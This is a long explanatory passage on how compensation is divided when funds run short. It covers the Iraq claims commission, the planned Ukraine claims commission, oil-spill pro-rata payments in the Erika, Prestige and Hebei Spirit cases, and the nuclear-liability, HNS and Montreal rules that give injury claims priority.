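The Commission tried to check that governments distributed the money. It already required them to submit reports and, under decision 48, to return undistributed money. From September 2003 it also required audit certificates. The Council later called in three governments whose obligations were more than a year overdue, and two sent representatives in January 2005. The Commission had good reason to use governments, since it had no practical way of its own to find over a million people in dozens of countries.

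Individuals lost their awards if their governments could not find them by the final deadline, which the UN Compensation Commission's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities* gives as 30 September 2006. Kuwait's oil company, by contrast, kept its claim for another 15 years and collected all of it.

### A commission for Ukraine

Bettauer, who represented the United States on the Governing Council, says the Commission was possible because the Security Council agreed, the aggressor was clear and funding was readily available. In 2022 he wrote that Russia's war against Ukraine called for a similar process and that frozen Russian assets could provide at least part of the money, but that Russia's veto ruled out setting up the process through the Security Council.

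Ukraine and its supporters therefore turned to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. On 16 December 2025, at a conference in The Hague, 34 states and the EU signed the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025). The convention covers damage from Russia's wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022. The commission is the second of three planned stages. A Register of Damage already collects claims, the commission will decide them and set the awards, and a compensation fund would pay. The fund does not exist, and the Council of Europe's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) says the interested parties are still exploring where its money might come from.

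The Claims Commission does not exist yet either. The Council of Europe's *International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026) lists 41 signatories to the convention as of 6 October 2026, of which ten states and the EU had ratified it. The convention needs 25 ratifications, 14 more than it had, and the ratifying parties must account for at least half of the Register's 2025 budget. It takes effect about three months after both conditions are met. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reports that about ten more countries had told Ukraine they would ratify soon, which would still leave the total short of 25.

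### What the convention settles about money and order

Under Article 21, the members expect Russia to fund the compensation and don't have to contribute themselves. Claimants also can't enforce an award in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. A Ukrainian family could therefore hold a final award for a destroyed home and be unable to collect it.

Article 22, a single sentence, is the convention's only article on how to pay. Once funding is available, the Assembly "may consider the mechanics for the payment of compensation awarded", which could include payment from a fund that states set up or designate for the purpose. The article contains no priority rule, pro-rata rule or minimum payment. Each member of the Assembly has one vote, and since the convention requires no special majority for this decision, two-thirds of the votes cast would be enough.

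Article 10 of the convention deals with the order in which claims are examined, but not the order in which they are paid. The Claims Commission's Council, which has nine to fifteen members, must adopt rules on "the order of priority for the review, assessment, and decision of Claims", which the Assembly then approves. A preparatory committee that first met in June 2026 is drafting the rules for the different bodies.

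Ukraine's government has a stake in these decisions because the state and its local authorities can claim for their own losses. If Ukraine sits on the Council, it must abstain from votes on evidence, valuation and individual awards. That list does not include the order of examination, and the convention has no similar restriction on Ukraine's vote in the Assembly about payment.

A settlement with Russia could also create a shortfall. Article 28 allows Russia to join if it accepts responsibility and agrees to provide the means to pay the awards "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine". Ukraine's government could therefore accept less than the total of all awards, perhaps as part of a peace agreement. The Assembly would then have to divide the smaller sum among the claimants, and the convention has no rule for doing so. The convention also does not guarantee interest, although the Council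 could address this when it adopts its approach to compensation.

### Why filing first is not being paid first

The Register of Damage looks more like a copy of the Iraq model. It opened to individuals in April 2024, and by late April 2026 it had recorded over 45,000 claims for dead or missing relatives and for damaged or destroyed buildings. Only on 29 April 2026 did it open categories for businesses and for the Ukrainian state, according to Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* (2026). (The Register also labels its categories with letters, but there B stands for the state and C for companies and other organisations.)

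Individuals have not always been able to file first, however. The Register opened its categories for people who had lost access to healthcare or education only in September 2026, about five months after it began taking claims from businesses. By the end of that month, all 43 categories were open, and the Register had received 195,000 claims and recorded about 65,000 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026).

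The Register checks whether a claim is eligible and keeps the evidence, but it doesn't value the loss or order payment. Even an early award may not be paid early. In the Iraq case, the claim for putting out Kuwait's oil-well fires was awarded compensation in 1996 but received no payment until 1999. Decision 17, a rule about payment, put the small claimants first. Ukraine's claimants have no equivalent rule. If the Assembly chose a pro-rata rule, a widow who filed in 2024 and a steel company that filed in 2026 would receive the same percentage of their awards.

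Filing early could still help. If money arrives when the Claims Commission has decided only the claims of individuals, and the Assembly pays awards as they become final, individuals would be paid first without anyone having decided that they should be. Early filers would have no such advantage if the money arrived ten years later, when all the awards were ready.

The source of the money also affects whether the claimants paid last receive everything they are owed. The UN Compensation Commission could put Kuwait last and still eventually pay it because Iraq's oil revenue kept coming. For Ukraine, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly wants to use Russian state assets, according to PACE's *Russian assets should be used to pay Ukraine potentially ‘billions’ in compensation*. The convention leaves that dispute to separate negotiations, an omission that Just Security considers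 deliberate and sensible. But frozen assets are a fixed sum, and if that sum is too small, whoever comes last never receives the rest.

Paying individuals in full might also cost far more than it did for Iraq's victims, because so many of the losses are homes. A million awards of a hypothetical $50,000 would total $50 billion, nearly as much as the UN Compensation Commission awarded to everyone. A small first payment would be much easier to copy. At $2,500 for each of the 195,000 claims received so far, it would cost about $490 million. Mykola Tochytskyi, Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, told the Parliamentary Assembly's autumn session that people expect "at least a first real payment" and that trust in the system will not grow until they see one.

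## How is a percentage cut set while claims are still coming in?

Iraqi oil money kept refilling the UN Compensation Commission's fund, but for a tanker spill, the shipowner's insurer and the 1992 Fund (the main IOPC Fund) together pay only up to a fixed total.

The oil-spill conventions also require equal treatment of claimants, so a shortfall reduces all payments pro rata. But the courts took about 16 years to settle the total accepted losses after one of the spills described below, and almost 12 years after another. Fishermen and hotel owners need money long before that, so the 1992 Fund pays a provisional percentage of each accepted loss and revises it as the claims become clearer.

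### The formula and its two errors

In essence, the Fund's Executive Committee, a group of member states, uses this formula:

payment percentage = money available ÷ highest likely total of accepted claims

Suppose a fund has $100 million and expects to accept at most $200 million in claims, so it pays 50%. After it has paid 50% on the first $150 million, more claims come in and the total reaches $300 million. The fund now has $25 million left for the other $150 million. Late claimants get less than 17%, early ones have received 50%, and everyone should have had 33%. In general, if a fund has E to distribute, pays a percentage p on the first A of claims and ends up with a total of C, the later claimants receive

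(E − pA) / (C − A)

of their losses. If p is too high, they may receive nothing.

If the total comes to only $125 million, the fund could have paid everyone 80%. It has paid 50%, so it still holds $37.5 million that the victims are waiting for.

A fund that sets the percentage too low can correct it later with a top-up payment. If it sets the percentage too high, it would have to recover money from thousands of people who have probably spent it, or find money above its limit. The formula therefore uses the highest likely total of claims instead of the best guess, and victims often start with a low percentage.

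The main difficulty is predicting which claims the Fund or the courts will accept. Claimants can ask for any amount, the Fund's experts usually accept much less, and national courts may disagree with both. The number of claims does stop growing, because victims risk losing their rights if they don't sue within six years of a spill (IOPC Funds, 2013), whereas funds for slow-developing diseases must allow for claims that are decades away.

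### Erika: 80%, then 100%

The oil tanker Erika broke up off the coast of Brittany in December 1999. By early 2003 the 1992 Fund was paying 80% of each accepted loss, so the money available would be enough as long as accepted claims totalled no more than 1.25 times that amount. In February 2003, the IOPC Funds (2003) kept the percentage at 80% because the level of claims was still uncertain, but authorised the Fund's Director to raise it to 100% when he considered it safe.

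Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims* reports that the Director later raised payments from 80% to 100% of accepted losses. Someone with an accepted loss of €10,000 who had already received €8,000 could get the other €2,000. Because the committee had delegated the decision to the Director, claimants didn't have to wait for its next meeting. Holding back 20% delayed part of their money but didn't reduce the total they received.

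### Prestige: from 15% to 30%

The Prestige spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil off Spain in November 2002. The oil also reached France, and Portugal had costs for preventive measures. Compensation for the spill was limited to €171.5 million, of which the shipowner owed €22.8 million. The shipowner's insurer would normally have started paying claimants directly, but its lawyers warned that Spanish courts might ignore those payments and make it pay twice. The shipowner therefore deposited the money in court, and the 1992 Fund paid claimants from its own share.

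In May 2003 the Executive Committee set the percentage at 15%. Based on figures from the three governments and the Fund's experts, the damage could reach €1 billion (IOPC Funds, 2016). The limit was about 17% of that, so 15% left a small margin. In February 2004 the governments' new estimates totalled slightly more than €1 billion, nearly all of it in Spain and France (IOPC Funds, *Incidents involving the 1992 Fund*, 2004).

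By October 2005 the governments' total had risen to €1.05 billion, and the Director expected the percentage to stay at 15% for years. He proposed that the Fund divide by the amount it was likely to owe in the end, instead of by everything people had claimed or might claim. Its experts' work suggested that this amount was at most €573 million. Dividing €171.5 million by €573 million gives 29.9%, so the percentage could double to 30% without any new money.

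It was risky to rely on this lower total, so the Fund asked the three governments to protect it against paying too much. Each responded differently:

- Spain provided a bank guarantee and promised to compensate all claimants in Spain.
- France promised to stand last in the queue, behind the other claimants in France.
- Portugal declined to provide a guarantee and accepted 15% of its assessed claim, or €328,488.

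The 30% rate applied in Spain and France from April 2006. The Fund had already used a bank guarantee in 2003 to pay Spain faster. It had then assessed only €107 million of the Spanish Government's first claim of €383.7 million. It paid 15% of the assessed part, about €16 million, and advanced another €41.5 million to bring the total to 15% of the whole claim. The guarantee covered the advance, which Spain had promised to repay if the Fund's governing bodies required it.

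### Which losses belong in the divisor?

The Spanish Supreme Court fixed the damages in December 2018. After corrections, the total was €1,439.08 million. The 1992 Fund was liable for only €884.98 million of this, according to the IOPC Funds (2019).

The other €554.1 million, all awarded to the Spanish state, was for two kinds of harm that the conventions do not cover. According to IOPC Funds' *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2019), the court set pure environmental damage, meaning harm to the ecosystem beyond what a clean-up could repair, at 30% of the state's other losses, or €240.9 million. It then added those losses and the environmental damage together and awarded 30% of the total, or €313.2 million, for moral damage, meaning the public's anger, fear and frustration. Only the shipowner's side had to pay these sums, and the court held the insurer liable up to its policy limit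 of $1 billion.

The payment percentage depends heavily on which of these amounts goes into the divisor:

| Divisor | Amount | Share that €171.5 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| The Director's estimate of 2005 | €573 million | 29.9% |
| The full judgment | €1,439 million | 11.9% |
| The judgment without environmental and moral damage | €885 million | 19.4% |
| All established losses, with interest | €1,167 million | 14.7% |

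The Fund's final figure was 15.22%, close to the last row but not equal to it. In a second paper under the same title, the IOPC Funds (2019) derive it from two separate sums. After setting aside small amounts for others, the Fund had €147.6 million of its own share for the claimants in the Spanish case. Divided by €1,166.78 million, that gives 12.65%. The shipowner's €22.8 million, divided by €884.98 million, adds 2.57 percentage points.

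The larger divisor includes about €265 million in interest built up over almost 17 years. The remaining €17 million or so presumably comes from claims outside the Spanish judgment. Neither divisor includes environmental or moral damage. If the Fund had counted them, every claimant with a payable loss would have received less, and part of the money would have gone towards harm that the conventions exclude.

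The Fund held back money so that it could treat claimants outside the Spanish case equally. It kept €800,000, about 12.7% of the €6.3 million at stake, for 42 lawsuits still pending in France. It also kept €4,800 for Portugal, which had received 15% and would need another 0.22% to catch up.

Spain's Supreme Court dismissed the Fund's objection that Article 18.7 of its convention lets its Assembly decide how to divide the money, according to the CML CMI Database. A court in La Coruña distributed €51.7 million in November 2019 to recipients including the Spanish and French states, according to Griggs in Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*.

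The Director's 2005 estimate was far too low. The court accepted €885 million in payable losses before interest, 54% more than the €573 million he had considered the likely maximum. The biggest disagreement was over the Spanish Government's claims, which the Fund's experts had assessed at €300.2 million. The experts considered the clean-up excessive in places, deducted VAT, and excluded aid that Spain had paid people without checking their losses. The court awarded Spain €803 million, including VAT.

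Even so, the Fund had not overpaid Spain, since the €114 million it had sent to the government was only about 14% of that award. Individual claimants in France had received 30% of their assessed losses, twice the final percentage. The extra 15 points on their €19 million in assessed claims cost just under €3 million. The French state was to be paid last, and its €67.5 million award was worth about €10 million at the final percentage, more than enough to cover the overpayment.

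Individuals and local bodies held €14.4 million of the €885 million in payable awards, or 1.6%. Paying those awards in full, without interest, would have taken about 8% of the available money. The equal-treatment rule barred the Fund from choosing to pay them first, but a government could free up money for them by holding back its own claim. Many Spanish fishermen had less need of this, because their government had already compensated them and included those payments in its claim.

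### Hebei Spirit: seven years at 35%

On 7 December 2007 a drifting crane barge struck the anchored tanker Hebei Spirit off the west coast of South Korea, spilling about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil. The compensation limit was KRW 321.6 billion, or roughly £200 million. In June 2008 the Executive Committee lowered the payment percentage to 35%, where it stayed until October 2015.

The possible totals were far apart. In October 2011, the IOPC Funds (2011) estimated the likely losses at KRW 283 billion, down from KRW 453 billion in June 2010. At KRW 283 billion, the Fund could have paid everyone in full. But people had claimed KRW 4,017 billion in court, of which the limit would have covered only 8%.

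Korean courts had tended to follow the Fund's assessments after earlier spills, which was a reason to trust the lower figure. But this time, most claimants who had received interim compensation refused to settle and continued their lawsuits. The Director recommended staying at 35% because he could not predict what the courts would decide.

The committee had in fact offered to pay 100% earlier that year, if South Korea protected the Fund against overpayment. It asked for three safeguards:

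- a promise by the government to pay all accepted claims in full, even above the limit
- a promise to reimburse the Fund if a Korean court ordered it to pay more than its limit
- a bank guarantee of KRW 130 billion

It specified which of two Korean banks had a good enough credit rating to issue the guarantee. In August 2011 the government declined because of the administrative burden, even though it knew the percentage would probably stay at 35%.

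Claimants suffered less from this than one might expect from the number. The shipowner's insurer, the Skuld Club, had agreed to pay accepted claims in full until its own share ran out. By August 2013 it had paid KRW 172 billion of the KRW 187 billion it then expected to owe, so the Fund did not yet have to pay. Fujita (2018) explains that a special law of 2008 also authorised the government to cover the rest of a claim if the insurer and the Fund paid only a percentage.

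Waiting for an assessment was still a problem, but under the same law, people who had gone six months without an offer could borrow a fixed sum from the government. By June 2011 the government had made 21,282 such loans, totalling KRW 50.7 billion. It had also given residents KRW 117 billion in hardship payments, which it treated as donations and did not claim back from the Fund.

### Standing last in the queue

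In January 2013 the Korean court dividing the shipowner's money assessed the losses at KRW 738 billion. Claimants, the insurer and the Fund filed about 150,000 objections. The IOPC Funds (2014) then calculated what share of the losses the limit would cover under four different totals, with and without the claims on which Korean authorities had agreed to be paid last.

| Possible total of accepted claims | KRW billion | Share that KRW 321.6 billion would cover |
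|---|---|---|
| Claims still in dispute plus those settled | 1,254 | 25.7% |
| The same, without state claims standing last | 1,033 | 31.1% |
| The court's assessment | 738 | 43.6% |
| The same, without state claims standing last | 518 | 62.1% |

When a government is paid last, its claims are left out of the total used to calculate the percentage. If S is the total of those claims, the percentage for everyone else rises from E/C to E/(C − S). On the court's assessment, S was KRW 220 billion. If the government's claims had been paid at the same rate as the others, they would have received 43.6%, or about KRW 96 billion. Leaving that money to the other claimants would raise their percentage by 18.5 points.

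By the court's figures, the Korean authorities would have received nothing for their claims, because the KRW 518 billion in claims ahead of theirs exceeded the limit.

When a state promises to be paid last, the benefit to other claimants depends on how much of its claim the Fund or the courts would otherwise have accepted. By August 2013 the Korean authorities had promised to be paid last on claims with a face value of KRW 612 billion, but the Fund's experts had accepted only KRW 17 billion of that, so by their figures the promise freed very little money.

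The Fund also found it hard to establish what the promise covered. When it asked for a list in 2011, the government replied that it did not manage these claims centrally. The Fund's staff then went through the files and found 71 claims from 34 agencies and local authorities. These bodies had not yet agreed on an order of priority.

In October 2014 the fund appeared able to pay 62.1% of each claim, but the Director recommended keeping the percentage at 35%. About 60% of the claims in court were still pending, and in the worst case in the table the limit would cover only a quarter of the losses. Putting some claims last in line had made it safer to pay 35% but had not raised the percentage.

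### Raising the percentage in Korea

By March 2016 the courts had resolved 93% of the claims, for a total of KRW 388 billion. The IOPC Funds (2016) used two scenarios for the rest. If the courts accepted the pending claims in full, the total would be KRW 746 billion and the limit would cover 43% of it. If they awarded only what the first court had assessed, the total would be KRW 447 billion and the limit would cover 72%.

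The Director considered the second scenario a realistic maximum. He subtracted 12 percentage points as a safety margin and recommended raising the percentage from 50%, where it had been since October, to 60%. At 60%, accepted claims could reach KRW 536 billion before the money ran out, about 20% more than the total in the second scenario.

By this time the Korean Government was the only claimant the Fund was paying. The government had paid the victims 100% of their assessed losses and taken over their claims, so a higher percentage reimbursed the government faster but gave the victims nothing extra. For the same reason, the government's promise to be paid last no longer affected the percentage.

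Accepted losses finally totalled KRW 432.9 billion across 59,597 claims, according to the IOPC Funds (2019). The courts had rejected another 67,886 claims. The total was about a tenth of the KRW 4,227 billion claimed, but 53% higher than the experts' 2011 estimate.

The limit covered 74% of the final total. In hindsight, the Fund could have paid more than twice the 35%, but paying 100% would have left it KRW 111 billion short. The bank guarantee it had asked for in 2011 would have been large enough to cover that gap.

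By October 2017, nearly ten years after the spill, the Fund had paid KRW 67.3 billion, half of what it would eventually pay the Korean Government. It advanced another KRW 40 billion the next month. It paid the last KRW 27.5 billion in April 2019, after the two sides signed an agreement that protected the Fund against further lawsuits. The Fund's caution therefore mainly delayed payments to the Korean state, which was able to wait. Without the special law, tens of thousands of small claimants would have had to wait instead, and would have received about three-quarters of their losses in the end.

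### A higher limit for some countries

South Korea had not joined the Supplementary Fund when the Hebei Spirit was hit. The fund, which has operated since 2005, raises the total available for a spill in a member country from 203 million to 750 million units of account. Korea joined after the spill, as Riviera's *Korea signs up to the supplementary fund* reports.

At the exchange rate used for the Hebei Spirit, the higher limit would have been almost KRW 1,190 billion. This would have covered all of the final total and about 95% of the highest total in the October 2014 table. It would have covered only 28% of the amount claimed in court, so the committee might still have started with a reduced percentage, but it could have raised that percentage to 100% much sooner.

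The same limit would have come to about €950 million for the Prestige, enough to pay the €885 million in accepted losses but not all of the interest.

Most of the 1992 Fund's member states don't have this protection. In November 2025 the Fund had 122 members, and 33 of them also belonged to the Supplementary Fund, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds*. A spill as costly as the Hebei Spirit's would still cause a shortfall in any of the other 89.

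No current incident appears to be under a percentage cut. IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025) lists no incident involving the Supplementary Fund, and the IOPC Funds (2026) knew of no new incident for the 1992 Fund as of 25 February 2026. The open cases are mostly small compared with the limit. For the Bow Jubail, which spilled fuel oil in Rotterdam in 2018, the IOPC Funds (2025) decided to collect £6.5 million in contributions, although assessment of some of the largest claims had not yet started. A Nigerian court has awarded $97 million over the sinking of the barge Redfferm, well below the limit of about $270 million, and the 1992 Fund disputes the claims.

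The member states are more worried about the 600 to 1,100 tankers in the "shadow fleet", many of which may have no reliable insurance. If an insurer fails to pay, victims won't necessarily receive a smaller percentage of their claims, because the 1992 Fund can pay in its place. After the Alfa I sank near Piraeus in 2012, the Fund settled the main clean-up contractor's claim for €12 million. It has since been trying to recover €5.26 million of that from the ship's insurer, which is in liquidation.

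## Should injured people be paid before those who lost property?

The oil-spill funds pay the same percentage of each claim, whether it comes from a fisherman who lost income, a hotel that lost guests or a state that cleaned up the beach. A nuclear accident can also kill people or make them ill, and several countries' nuclear laws put claims for death and injury ahead of claims for property damage.

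The operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, but the state may cap that liability, so the money can run short, as it can after an oil spill. Two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, set the basic rules. Under the 1997 version of the Vienna Convention, a state normally has to make at least 300 million special drawing rights (the unit of account behind the oil-spill limits) available to victims. That was about $411 million in May 2020, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's commentary, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (2020).

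### Five ways to divide the money

Eight of the 34 countries in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table of national rules give injured people some preference by law. Ten have no rule for ranking claims, among them Japan and South Korea. The Agency updated the table in February 2026, but many entries are older, and those for Romania and Slovenia date from 2017. The main approaches are:

| Rule when money runs short | Countries |
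|---|---|
| Injury and death first, everything else from what remains | Romania, United Arab Emirates |
| A basic payment for injuries first, then all remaining claims in proportion | France |
| Two-thirds of the money for injury and death | Netherlands, Slovenia |
| The same percentage for everyone | Sweden, Finland, Italy, Hungary, Norway |
| Government or parliament decides after the accident | Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland |

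(Slovakia, Spain and Poland also divide the money by when people claim, and in the United States the Price-Anderson Act has the nuclear regulator propose a plan after the accident.)

The Agency's labels do not reliably show these differences. It lists Italy and Hungary as having "priority rules", although their laws cut every claim by the same proportion. It lists Mexico as having none, although Mexican law gives priority to claims for death, total disability and partial disability.

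In France, the basic payments follow the rules for accidents at work and occupational diseases. Any part of an injury claim that these payments don't cover then ranks equally with property claims.

Dutch and Slovenian law differ on who can claim the last third of the money. In the Netherlands, it is open to property claims and to any injury claims that the first two-thirds could not cover. If injury claims don't use up the first two-thirds, the surplus goes to the other claimants. In Slovenia, according to the Agency's summary of the law, the last third goes only to claims for damage other than injury.

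Finland and Hungary can limit payments to a provisional percentage while claims are still coming in, much as the oil-spill funds do. Norway also cuts payments proportionally by default, but its health minister can decide to pay claims for death and injury first.

The countries in the last row leave even more undecided. The German government can issue a provisional ordinance until parliament passes an act, and the Swiss parliament can settle the distribution by an order not subject to a referendum. In Belgium, the King and the Council of Ministers decide. Canada's government could even exclude a whole class of damage from compensation.

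Waiting until after an accident to set the order of payment has some merit, because the cost of putting the injured first depends on the size of their claims, which nobody knows beforehand. But once the claims are in, every group also knows which order would suit it, and the most influential groups can lobby for theirs. France has a sensible compromise in which the law fixes the order in advance and the government has six months after the accident to work out how to apply it.

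### How injury got priority in the Vienna Convention

The strict preference comes from a treaty. IAEA's *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1998), which states adopted in 1997, gives priority to claims for loss of life or personal injury whenever the damage exceeds, or is likely to exceed, the money available. (Claims that people bring more than ten years after the accident cannot reduce what earlier claimants receive, even if the late claims are for injury.)

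The negotiators added this rule partly because they were also expanding the types of loss covered. The 1963 convention covered death, injury and property damage, and left other losses to national law. The Chernobyl accident showed that national courts might disagree about those other losses, such as a farmer's lost sales when customers feared contamination. The Protocol therefore added several kinds of loss, including lost income and the costs of restoring the environment and taking preventive measures. According to the IAEA, negotiators feared that so many new claims on a limited sum would endanger compensation for deaths and injuries, so they gave those claims priority to protect the victims "likely to suffer most".

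Some delegates objected early on that the rule might discourage people from taking preventive measures, and that social security could cover most injuries anyway. A first draft would have reserved a percentage of the money for injury claims and made special provision for cases where a health insurer had already paid. The negotiators eventually dropped these details and left it to national law to determine how the principle would apply.

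As a result, it's unclear how strict the priority must be. The natural reading is that no property owner gets anything until every injured person has received the full award, and the laws of Romania and the United Arab Emirates use much the same words. Yet Poland, which is also bound by the Protocol, sets aside only 10% of the operator's guarantee for injuries. The Paris Convention has no such priority. States amended it in 2004 without adding one, and their explanatory report gives no reason.

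### The same rules with $3 billion

In the earlier example, a $10 billion fund faced $40 billion in claims, and paying the injured first still left firms and governments with 14.3% of their claims. The choice is harder if the fund has only $3 billion, because the injured alone were awarded $5 billion.

| Rule | 100,000 injured people | 5,000 firms | 10 governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pro rata | 7.5%, or $3,750 each | 7.5%, or $225,000 each | 7.5%, or $150 million each |
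| Strict preference | 60%, or $30,000 each | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dutch two-thirds rule | 41.6%, or about $20,800 each | 2.6%, or about $79,000 each | 2.6%, or about $53 million each |
| Slovenian two-thirds rule | 40%, or $20,000 each | 2.9%, or about $86,000 each | 2.9%, or about $57 million each |
| French rule with a basic payment of $15,000 | 32.7%, or about $16,400 each | 3.9%, or about $117,000 each | 3.9%, or about $78 million each |

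Under the Dutch rule, the injured first receive $2 billion, which covers 40% of their awards and leaves $3 billion unpaid. If the last $1 billion is then divided in proportion, it has to stretch over that $3 billion and the other claimants' $35 billion. This gives everyone another 2.6% of what they are still owed. In general, with E in the fund, C in total claims and injury claims of more than two-thirds of E, the last third pays

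(E/3) / (C − 2E/3)

of every remaining claim.

The Slovenian version looks almost the same here, but it can pay the injured a lower percentage of their claims than property owners. If the injured held $35 billion of the claims and property owners only $5 billion, the injured would get $2 billion, or 5.7% of their claims, while the property owners would get $1 billion, or 20%. The Dutch rule would pay the injured 8.2% and the property owners 2.6%. Under that rule, the injured can never get a lower percentage than the property owners, because unpaid injury claims also share in the last third.

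The French result depends on the size of the basic payment, which the table sets at $15,000 only as an illustration. A basic payment of $20,000 would produce the Dutch figures, and one of $30,000 would use up the fund and give the same result as strict preference.

With $10 billion in the fund, though, the French and Dutch rules would give very different results. The Dutch rule would pay the injured in full, since their $5 billion in claims is less than two-thirds of the fund. The French rule would pay each injured person the $15,000 minimum and then about 22% of the rest of their award, the same rate as everybody else. Altogether, the injured would receive 45% of their awards.

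### Who holds the injury claim?

Someone other than the injured person often has a claim for the injury too. A health insurer or social security fund that has paid the hospital may hold a subrogated claim for the bill. If that claim keeps the priority given to injury claims, part of the money that the law set aside for injured people goes to institutions.

Slovenia prevents this by treating health and social insurers' recovery claims as claims for other damage. Suppose insurers have already paid half of every injury award in the $3 billion example. The victims are still owed $25,000 each, or $2.5 billion in total, and the insurers claim the other $2.5 billion.

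If the insurers share the money set aside for injuries, $2 billion has to cover $5 billion in claims. Each victim gets another $10,000, for a total of $35,000, and the insurers recover $1 billion. Under the Slovenian rule, the whole $2 billion goes to the victims, who each get another $20,000, for a total of $45,000. The insurers share the last third with the firms and governments and recover only about $67 million.

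This hardly affects the firms and governments, whose share falls from 2.9% to 2.7%. Under a strict preference, they would even gain from moving the insurers down, because the fund could then pay the victims' remaining $2.5 billion in full and have $500 million left for everyone else, who would otherwise get nothing.

The Vienna Protocol allows insurers to sue for claims they have taken over, but does not specify whether those claims keep their priority. An insurer would have a good argument that they do, because a claim for a hospital bill is still a claim about an injury, whoever brings it. Slovenia's rule largely answers the delegates who thought that social security made priority unnecessary, because it limits priority to the part of the loss that the victim still bears after insurance has paid. Victims whom insurance has not paid need the priority most.

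National law also has to define which losses count as injury. According to the IAEA, medical costs and lost earnings may count separately as economic loss if national law doesn't include them in personal injury. Spain ranks financial losses from an injury third, alongside property damage. A Spanish worker with radiation sickness could therefore have a much higher priority for the illness itself than for lost wages.

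### Chemicals at sea and attacks on aircraft

Outside the nuclear field, the treaty most similar to the Dutch rule is the *International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2010), usually called the HNS Convention after the "hazardous and noxious substances" it covers. Like the oil-spill system, it combines the shipowner's capped liability with an international fund, for a total of up to 250 million units of account.

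Claims for death and injury have priority until they reach two-thirds of the total. Beyond that point they rank equally with all other claims, so in the $3 billion example the injured would again receive 41.6% and the others 2.6%. The drafters presumably departed from the oil-spill model because a cargo of chemicals or liquefied gas is much more likely than crude oil to kill people.

The convention will enter into force on 29 November 2027, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026), and thirteen states had joined it by the end of June 2026. The new fund is to share its headquarters and Director with the oil-spill funds, so the same office will apply an equal percentage to all claims after an oil spill but put injuries first after a spill covered by the HNS Convention.

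Unlike Slovenian law, the HNS Convention lets the shipowner or its insurer take over the full rights of any victim it has paid. Other payers, such as health insurers, can do so as far as national law allows. So an insurer that pays an injured sailor would seem to take over the sailor's priority too.

In shipping law, the *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* already did something similar by setting aside a separate amount for death and injury claims. If that amount falls short, the unpaid balance of those claims ranks "rateably", or proportionally, with property claims. States may also rank damage to harbours, waterways and navigation aids ahead of other property damage, as long as this does not reduce the rights of the injured.

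The *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, adopted in Montreal, covers people on the ground who suffer damage when someone hijacks or attacks an aircraft. The airline would be liable up to a limit based on the aircraft's weight, and an international fund would add up to 3 billion special drawing rights (about $4.1 billion at the May 2020 rate). If that isn't enough, claims for death, bodily injury and mental injury are paid first, in proportion to their size, and other claims get only what is left.

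Because the first group is paid before everyone else, the Montreal convention defines mental injury narrowly. It covers only a recognisable psychiatric illness that resulted from a bodily injury or from direct exposure to the likelihood of imminent death or injury. Someone who became severely depressed after losing a home while away at work would have only a property claim, and would have to wait until the first group had been paid.

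### A burned-down house and a broken wrist

The most serious problem with putting injury first is that the class includes everyone who fits its definition, even people with minor injuries. The victims who suffer most are likely to be among the dead and injured, but a strict preference also means that someone whose wrist has healed receives money before a family that has lost its house and farm.

Money also doesn't necessarily do more to relieve a worse harm. Compensation can house a homeless family, for example, but can't bring back a child who died. The better argument for paying injured people first is that they often face medical bills and can no longer earn a living. This argument is about need, which is also why the UN Compensation Commission paid displaced workers early, and it applies to some uninjured people too.

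Paying injured people first can leave families who lost their homes with little or nothing. Suppose that $4 billion of the firms' claims in the $3 billion example belonged instead to 20,000 families who had each lost a $200,000 home. A pro-rata rule would pay each family $15,000, the Dutch rule about $5,300 and a strict preference nothing. If lawmakers put the families in the first class with the injured, everyone in that class would receive 33% of their claim. Each family would get about $66,700, and each injured person's payment would fall from $30,000 to about $16,700. Moving lost homes into the first class would therefore replace one odd result with another, since the largest payments would go to the owners of the most valuable houses.

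A two-thirds limit on injury claims doesn't help these families much either. Compared with a strict preference, it costs the injured about $920 million, most of which goes to firms and governments because they hold most of the other claims. The limit helps more when the fund is larger. With $10 billion in the fund and 200,000 injured people, a strict preference would give the injured the whole fund, while the Dutch rule would pay them about 70% and everyone else nearly 9%.

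It seems better to narrow what receives priority. Mexico does this by type of injury, giving priority to disabilities but not to injuries that heal, such as a hurt wrist. France limits the amount that receives priority, so a highly paid victim's full loss need not be paid before everyone else's. The French approach leaves something for people who lost their homes without making a court compare families' suffering. Its weakness is that a seriously injured person may receive less than half of their award even when the fund could have paid it in full.

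Early payments can also help. The Montreal convention allows the fund to make advance payments to individuals to meet their "immediate economic needs", whether they were injured or lost their home. The fund may deduct the advance from a later payment, but the article on advance payments has no provision for recovering it from someone who turns out to be owed nothing more. A homeless family could therefore get help in the first weeks even if injury claims later used up the rest of the fund.

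### Should clean-up come first?

Other delegates worried that paying injury claims first could discourage preventive measures, which in nuclear law can range from handing out iodine pills to evacuating a whole city. If a town evacuates a contaminated district or a contractor seals a leak, fewer people become ill, and there are fewer injury claims to pay. But a town council or contractor that expects to be paid only after thousands of injury claims might hesitate to spend the money.

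This matters more for a small municipality or a private salvage company, which may not be able to risk going unpaid, than for a national government, which will presumably evacuate a city whether or not a fund repays it.

Spain's law partly addresses this concern by ranking preventive measures and environmental restoration second, behind death and bodily injury but ahead of property. Under the HNS Convention, by contrast, a shipowner who voluntarily spends money to prevent damage ranks equally with other claimants, and so presumably behind the injury claims that have priority.

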